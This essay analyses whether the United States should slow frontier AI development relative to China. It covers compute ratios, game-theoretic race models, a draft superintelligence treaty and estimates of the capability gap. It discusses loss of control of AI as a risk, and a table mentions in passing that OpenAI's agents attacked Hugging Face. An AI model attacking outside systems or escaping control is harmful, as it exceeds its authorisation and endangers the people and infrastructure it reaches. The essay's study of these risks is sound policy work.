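Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute in a single project while the United States could not, because American companies compete with each other and antitrust law restricts what they can do together. By his national ratio, China's total compute is about 11 per cent of America's. A company with more than that share of American compute could therefore match China even if China used every chip for research, which would require it to stop serving its users. If China pooled only half its chips, a company with about 6 per cent of American compute could match it. Beijing might also struggle to gather the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

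Parrack's argument depends more on export controls working. If China doubled its compute while American compute stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the leading companies would fall from 3.5 to about 1.8, and the American advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. If China quadrupled its compute, the Chinese company would be slightly ahead.

China's own factories are unlikely to supply that many chips soon. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* likewise predicts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. The greater danger comes from smuggling, renting and sales that Washington allows. NDTV reported in September that Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips. A cap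 on research compute could add to the pressure for such sales, because chipmakers that sold less at home would have more reason to look for Chinese buyers.

Tighter controls have drawbacks too. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, argues that letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad drew their business away from China's own chipmakers. It also cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is a short time in which to judge their effect.

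The United States could also lose its lead by misjudging how far ahead it was. A company at half speed loses only a month and a half of its lead in three months, so an error would do limited damage if someone measured the gap that often and the company could speed up again. Parrack's reserve of chips offers further protection, but it may not make up for having weaker models. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like its Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure before the defenders had anything comparable. Defenders with nine times as many weaker models might not have found those weaknesses in time.

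### What a wider lead does to Beijing

The position depends on a longer lead now and Chinese cooperation later, but these may work against each other. Anthropic thinks they go together, because a large lead would give Washington influence over AI safety in China and leverage to get Beijing's cooperation, but it gives no example of this happening. China would have more to gain from an agreement that slowed a distant leader. But it would have little reason to sign one that kept it behind, especially while Washington was withholding the chips it needed to catch up.

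Beijing's first reaction was hostile. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge is partly accurate, since the plan does include such barriers, though state media would probably have criticized it anyway. Lorenzo Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, expects Amodei's hostile language about China to make cooperation harder in the West as well. It cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but the study did not test political leaders. China can also retaliate. NDTV points to its control of rare earths, which American manufacturers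 need for missiles and drones.

A columnist in The New Indian Express applies a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist reads the model as showing that the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not stop it. Chip controls could still slow the sprint and make the leader's pause safer. They would give China no reason to pause as well, and sharing evidence about AI incidents might, yet the columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. In recommendations published after the employees' statement of July, the Institute for Progress calls for the United States to keep its lead and also use the dialogue with China to write joint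 guidelines and prepare verification.

Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead should cover, by how much and for how long. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before accepting pacing a similar question, and none had a clear answer. Amodei's "as large as possible" doesn't specify a size either.

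The lead the United States would need before slowing is roughly the time that safety work takes, plus a margin for error in measuring the lead, plus whatever lead it wants to keep at the end. Using Amodei's lower figure of 12 months for safety work, and assuming three months each for the other two, the total is 18 months, against a current lead of about seven. On these figures, the United States could start slowing now only if it expected its lead to grow in the meantime or China to slow down too.

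## The case for a verified agreement that includes rivals

Amodei leaves an agreement with authoritarian governments until the last step of his plan. Other writers put it first, because they think those governments have their own reasons to accept limits.

The main reason to include rivals is that they too would be in danger if anyone lost control of an AI system. A system that nobody could stop would endanger the Chinese Communist Party along with everyone else, whether a Chinese or an American company built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. On this view, a government has to care about its own survival and believe that the danger is real to keep an agreement, but it doesn't have to be democratic or well disposed.

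### The game when a catastrophe hits both sides

The prisoner's dilemma table for the United States and China left out the danger that makes people want restraint. Suppose that whenever at least one country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that scores −6 for both, and that the scores are otherwise unchanged. Racing while the other side holds back then has an expected score of 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, instead of 4. Mutual restraint still scores 3, so once p is above 0.1, a country does better by holding back if the other does too.

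The other scores change too. A country that holds back while its rival races expects −6p, and if both race, each expects 2 − 8p. With p at 0.2, the table becomes:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −1.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back as well (3 against 2). If China races, the United States does better by racing (0.4 against −1.2), because holding back alone would leave it exposed to the catastrophe and behind in the race. Mutual restraint and a general race are therefore both stable, since neither country would want to leave either one on its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is the same as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

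When a rival races, a country still does best to race too for any p below 1, but only if two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer doubled the probability of catastrophe, a general race would score 2 − 16p, and a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced if p exceeded 0.2. A second racer plausibly adds some risk, since competition gives both sides a reason to skimp on safety.

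### What verification is for

In the original game, somebody had to catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. With p at 0.2, a side that cheats and is certain never to be caught scores 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement. The inspectors' job therefore changes from deterring cheating to reassuring the other side, which will race if it believes the agreement has already failed.

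The more dangerous a government thinks the race is, and so the higher p is, the less sure it needs to be that its rival is holding back. If the United States thinks China is holding back with probability q, restraint is the better choice when q is above (2 − 2p)/(1 + 8p). That threshold is 100 per cent at p = 0.1, 77 per cent at 0.15, 62 per cent at 0.2 and 41 per cent at 0.3.

Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, and conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because they score mutual restraint ten times as high as a race. They justify the gap with three dangers that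 a country would have to survive to win: an attack by a rival that feared defeat, loss of control of the system, and the domestic power the system would give to whoever ran it. A government that took only one of these dangers seriously would want to be much more confident that its rival was holding back.

Katzke and Futerman also think that a treaty limited to superintelligence would largely avoid the problem of telling military from civilian AI. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can find, and a state could keep its military systems out of those buildings. They concede that this approach would fail if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less compute.

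### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by philosophers and AI researchers, presents the most explicit published model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win scores 1, and a safe defeat scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Loss of control is a catastrophe that scores −C for both states. The other parameters are the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty of the technology, which determines how reliably being ahead or racing leads to a win. Because a state that pauses can still win, pausing in this model is closer to developing at the safest speed than to stopping completely.

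If two equally capable states face low uncertainty and the winner takes everything (W = 1), each wins half the time when both pause, for an expected score of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent and its expected score is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. The two scores are equal when C is about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable if both governments put C above that. A race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9, when each state would pause even if the other raced.

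The same formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals under other assumptions:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing against a racer pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These thresholds are low for anyone who has human extinction in mind. They depend mostly on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though median estimates for extinction itself are around 5 per cent. If a government instead puts the risk of racing at 1 per cent and still expects the same gain in speed, its threshold for a stable mutual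 pause, with equal rivals and a winner who takes everything, rises from 1.6 to about 38.

### Why a losing state may gamble

An agreement is easier to sustain between equal rivals than between unequal ones. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused. The follower could raise its own chance from 10 to about 33 per cent by racing while the leader paused, so it would keep to a mutual pause only if C were above 3.7, compared with 1.6 for an equal rival. The leader has so little to gain by sprinting that it would pause even against a racing follower once C passed about 1. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

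In this model, a wider lead makes the follower less willing to pause, which is a problem for the plan to widen the American lead first and bring China in later. The model probably overstates this effect, because it gives the follower the same boost from sprinting however few chips it has, and a country short of chips may not be able to sprint at all.

Fear of defeat has a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who reason that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the table with p at 0.2, if Beijing rated defeat as badly as catastrophe, at −6 instead of 0, and thought victory and defeat equally likely in a general race, it would need to be 80 per cent sure of American restraint before holding back, up from 62 per cent.

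Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that cares only about survival still builds superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds. If it does not, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would reverse that choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent. But a 10 per cent risk would still be very large, and each government would have to live with it every year the agreement lasted.

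### Whether both governments believe it

All of these arguments need both governments to think the danger is high, and the game changes if either one doubts it. If Washington put p at 0.2 and Beijing put it at 0.02, Beijing would expect 3.8 from racing against a restrained America and 3 from holding back. Verification would then have to deter as well as reassure, and it would have to catch a Chinese violation at least 41 per cent of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. That is slightly below the 50 per cent needed in the original game.

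Roussel and colleagues assume that the cost of catastrophe is the same for both states and that both know it, though they say a better model should allow for differing beliefs. They argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls covered Americans, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing or the White House sees the cost now. China's foreign ministry called the latest warnings "fearmongering", and the White House has also dismissed them.

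Katzke and Futerman assume rather than argue that governments already expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and put survival first. Their argument doesn't apply to an official who expects AI to be merely a very useful technology, wants to lead in it for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and gives little thought to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues have no formal model and make weaker claims. They think a race risks defeat, war and loss of control. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence but might start if Washington convinced it that a race was on. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, since few governments would bomb a nuclear power's data centres over something they consider fictional,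 but it also removes the motive for a treaty.

They are less confident in limits than the other writers. In the long run, they say, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which one country can do alone and then share. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a stolen or misused Soviet warhead would have threatened the United States too. Sharing ways to keep AI under control would follow the same logic. A sceptical rival would only have to use them, though sharing them would not slow anyone down.

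### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants the development of superintelligence halted, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most capable models from improving, for decades if necessary, while people kept using existing ones.

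The limits on training use the total number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers could keep such models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend training runs in the middle band and approve them in writing, and developers could use only methods from an approved list for these runs. The coalition could make exceptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving cars.

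The chip rules make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Smaller groups could stay where they were. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years, running continuously, to reach the banned level.

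Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. This is the most unusual part of their proposed agreement, and they say they would rather do without it. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the agreement would ban, can achieve today. They think enforcing the research ban is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Governments would check on these researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

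An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The head of that body could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is probably the only arrangement either government would accept, but it would let one member keep the limits too loose if algorithms improved faster than expected.

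Countries that joined the agreement would get security benefits and could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could bring in almost every country. They consider such broad membership essential because a pause by the United States alone would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

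Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk, impose large costs on industry and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. On surveillance, they argue that a race would concentrate power far more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political will grows. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit the first stage, though neither leader has described them as a step towards limits on training.

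The draft's restrictions also go further than those in the models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause together may still win safely, and the leader usually would, but under the draft nobody wins for decades. A country that expected to win would value that restraint much less, so it would have to see a greater risk in racing before it agreed.

### Showing a rival that you mean it

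Inspectors can establish what a country is doing with its chips, but not what it would do with a decisive lead. A state that expects the winner to crush it will find it hard to stop racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals. It uses "restraint" for a promise not to threaten another country's survival with powerful AI, which is different from a promise to slow AI development. The two are connected because a believable promise not to threaten rivals would reduce the winner's advantage, W. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a stable pause.

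A promise costs nothing to make, so a rival will look for signs that breaking it would be expensive. Patell and Guest sort the possible costs by when a state pays them and whether its later conduct makes a difference:

| Type of cost | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to an enemy |
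| Sunk cost: the state pays now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow such a pledge | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost: the state goes on paying, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost: the state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets left with a third party | The sum may have to be enormous |

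All of these ways to signal peaceful intent share two problems. First, a cost that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Second, governments change, so Beijing can infer little about the next president from a sincere promise by the current one. An aggressive state also has more to gain than a peaceful one from seeming peaceful, because it needs time before it can strike.

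Patell and Guest therefore look at ways to make a strike impossible rather than just discourage it, such as AI systems that refuse to help with one. But developers can't yet make their systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret system lacked the safeguard, and that the safeguarded systems would not help build a successor without it.

Patell and Guest's most concrete idea is to put chips in escrow. The United States would house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because America could use the chips throughout, no one would have to decide when to return them. But the host would need to act before American forces could retake the chips, and the chips would have to be worth more than whatever an attack might gain. Patell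 and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. They have more hope for a combination of weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible might need only modest reassurance.

A country that wanted to show it was slowing AI development could shut down its largest training clusters. Patell and Guest reject sunk costs as a signal because an aggressive state would willingly bear them while it waited to become dominant. A shutdown would be harder to fake because it would delay that dominance, but it would have to be large. On the estimate that America has nine times China's compute, America could switch off half and still have more than four times as much as China, so China would have little reason to be convinced.

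## The case that the threat from rivals is overstated

Most supporters and opponents of restraint agree that China is a determined rival close behind the United States. Some critics think this view is wrong, or that few of the people who rely on it have checked it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that people around the AI industry often tell him they are not China experts and then defend this argument anyway.

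The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, describes conversations at a conference in Berkeley where even technical staff at frontier companies assumed that "China will never slow down". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the United States and China. But the assumption could be true even if nobody has checked it, so critics also need evidence about China.

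### Talent, electricity and data

Qian thinks much of the alarm comes from what she calls the "but China" bundle, six supposed Chinese advantages that people cite against regulating AI in the United States: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely people and organisations adopt AI. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture.

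The worry about talent comes partly from well-known researchers who went back to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. These figures are good evidence against a brain drain, but they leave out researchers who trained in China and never left.

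China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less electricity per person. The per-person comparison matters little, because a data centre needs spare power regardless of the country's population. Her better argument is that electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but they are short of advanced chips and memory.

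Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and closed internet platforms give its AI companies an advantage in data. According to Qian, Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers. Chinese and American companies therefore do their pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, on much the same internet. Progress now comes more from post-training, in which a model learns from specialised examples and tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. Raw surveillance data is of little use for post-training. Chinese companies can, however, copy suitable examples through distillation, which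 partly makes up for China's weak data industry.

One argument is that the United States would lose its advantage at the frontier in a slowdown, while China would keep its strengths in commercial success, open models and diffusion. According to the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics separates the race for frontier capabilities from the races to spread AI at home and abroad. He thinks China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

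China's strength in open models is clearer. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face, which developers make by modifying existing models, now build on Chinese ones. This figure measures popularity among people who modify free models, and it excludes the strongest American models because their weights are not public. Slowing frontier research would also not stop American companies from selling their existing models.

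Some Chinese developers share Qian's doubts. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, however, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, though he saw its lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle.

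### Why no lead feels big enough

Qian's explanation for the alarm about China is psychological. She thinks many Americans are still shaken by DeepSeek and decide how large a lead they need by how threatened they feel, so a better benchmark result can't reassure them. They suspect that China has an advantage the benchmark doesn't measure. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a "permanent cudgel" against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI development.

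Qian's evidence is mostly a few conversations in Washington, but officials' remarks fit the pattern. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played two clips from members of Trump's cabinet in June. In one, Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. In the other, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". An official who wants the commercial and military benefits of leading would also want as large a lead as possible, so fear isn't the only possible reason for such remarks. Advocates of a longer lead could answer her by stating in advance how many months of lead would be enough for them to accept a slowdown.

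### What the leader would win

Bauschard questions whether a lead in AI would bring as much power as people expect. Amodei writes that if China led, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that even with a better model, someone still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

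He also points out that one country could have the best model while another had better robots or used AI in more factories. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, and that a slightly higher place on a leaderboard would not be a serious advantage. China would have a serious advantage if it could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover.

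Bauschard's point about factories does not necessarily favour the United States. If industry determines who can turn a good model into weapons, a small Chinese lead in models might be more dangerous than an equal American one. He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, and expects military dominance if they avoid it.

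Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead could itself cause a conflict, though he does not want the United States to stop while China continues. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could start one. Their examples of the American race narrative include the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, favoured measures to "slow geopolitical rivals". They cite *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on technology companies' part in the "AI race". Meta would gain from such measures, which is a reason to check Zuckerberg's claims but does not make them false.

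According to Rendall and colleagues, AI makes misjudgement more likely because governments can't count it as they count missiles, so they may disagree about who is ahead. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but this is a limited claim, because a country can be a strong competitor in AI without aiming for superintelligence.

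### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's September essay as a plan to hold China back. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports in *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", and points out that the ministry was treating a company head's blog post as if it were White House policy.

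Three Chinese experts made more detailed criticisms in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a republished Global Times report. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while proposing measures that Amodei had written would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation when people see it as "strategic infrastructure".

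China has its own proposals for governing AI. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026) reported that he also objected to the "overstretching" of national security, and placed the remark in the context of American-led restrictions on technology exports to China.

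The day before, China had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed as founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). China wants AI to be governed within the United Nations framework. It also promises, over five years, 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable", but none of the measures the ministry listed would limit how fast anyone develops it.

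Beijing objects to groups that leave it out. *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*, a report on the Hong Kong news site HK01, summarises a Global Times commentary that likened Amodei's plan to Washington's "Pax Silica" initiative, which excludes China. The commentary argued that China supplies too much AI for others to govern the technology without it.

People outside China make this argument too. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, criticises a coalition that Amodei proposed in June. Ryan argues that inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. His argument counts against a permanent coalition, but less against one that starts work while governments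 negotiate a wider agreement.

### The same argument with the countries reversed

A Chinese official could repeat the reasoning that Thompson describes and swap the countries. China should slow down, but it can't unless America does, and America won't. The official would have plenty of evidence:

| Claim about the rival | What Washington can point to | What Beijing can point to |
|---|---|---|
| It will not hold back | China's foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering" | Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins" |
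| It could win | Chinese models are months behind | American models are already ahead |
| It wants to dominate | China promotes its own models and rules abroad | The United States restricts chips, and Amodei wants a wider lead |
| It is careless | Chinese companies publish weights that nobody can recall | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

Beijing could also cite American conduct in earlier negotiations. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work on it.

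A refusal by China is weaker evidence of bad faith because an American government in the same position would probably refuse too. Each side may still be right to expect the other to race, as both players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Voters and courts can check what an American president does with a powerful AI system, and Americans may answer that this makes their government different from China's. But those checks mainly protect Americans. Someone in China has less reason to find them reassuring, since they can't vote in an American election.

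The United States could slow down briefly on its own and still be ahead, while China would fall further behind if it slowed alone. The argument that a rival won't stop is therefore a better excuse for China than for the United States, at least for a short slowdown.

### Why being behind may not be enough

Qian argues that talent, electricity and data will not make China speed up. But if American companies slow down, China can catch up without speeding up, so her evidence supports only a delay shorter than the American lead, not the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lin's estimate has the same limit, since he gave it while American companies were working at full speed.

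Opinions about the gap can also change quickly. In July 2026 a new Moonshot model "deflated" American companies' claims to be months ahead, according to WBUR's *Is China winning the AI race, and should Americans care?* (2026). One release is weak evidence of a trend, but a government that had planned a slowdown around the earlier claims would have wanted a margin for error.

Chinese statements about cooperation don't prove that China would cooperate, because they are very easy to make. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and rejects only the premise that its own progress is the problem. But judging by China's handling of Covid-19, she also expects that after a major AI incident it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

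Hostile statements also commit a government to little. Ten days after China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing, Xi agreed in Washington to a dialogue on AI. The Global Times itself warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such warnings are fearmongering.

People who worry about China also argue that underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the United States overestimates China, it loses time for safety work, but if it underestimates China, an authoritarian state may take a lead that nobody can reverse. However, losing control of AI could also be irreversible, and racing makes that more likely.

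Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 20. It would then be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than four times as bad as the Chinese lead. If Qian is right about China and the slowdown would raise the chance of that lead by about 5 points, the catastrophe would only have to be worse than the lead.

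## How far behind authoritarian states are and how they catch up

How long the United States could slow down before China overtook it depends on how far behind China is and how much of China's speed comes from following American companies. Most estimates of the gap fall between four and nine months. It is much harder to explain why the gap is so small when China has so few chips.

### How many months

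Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measured how long ago the best American model had scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier over those years was American, and at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

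Epoch AI found a shorter gap of four months when it compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 2026. This is almost the same as comparing China with the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights and the leading American ones were closed. But the two figures don't show that China gained three months, because Epoch used a more lenient test for the four-month figure. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The gap would have been six months if Epoch had used the open model's single best estimate.

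The estimated score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, depends heavily on the choice of test. The best estimate was 151.6 points, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, but the true score could plausibly have been between 148 and 159. The average gap of eight points looks larger than four months of progress. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

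The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides better evidence that China was catching up. According to NDTV, it found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On cyber tasks, a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind, according to an interview with the analyst Chris McGuire by Council on Foreign Relations president Froman (2026).

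Leaderboards are harder to interpret. War on the Rocks cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so two models that both answer everyday questions well can score almost the same and still differ a lot on hard ones. Rankings also change fast. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

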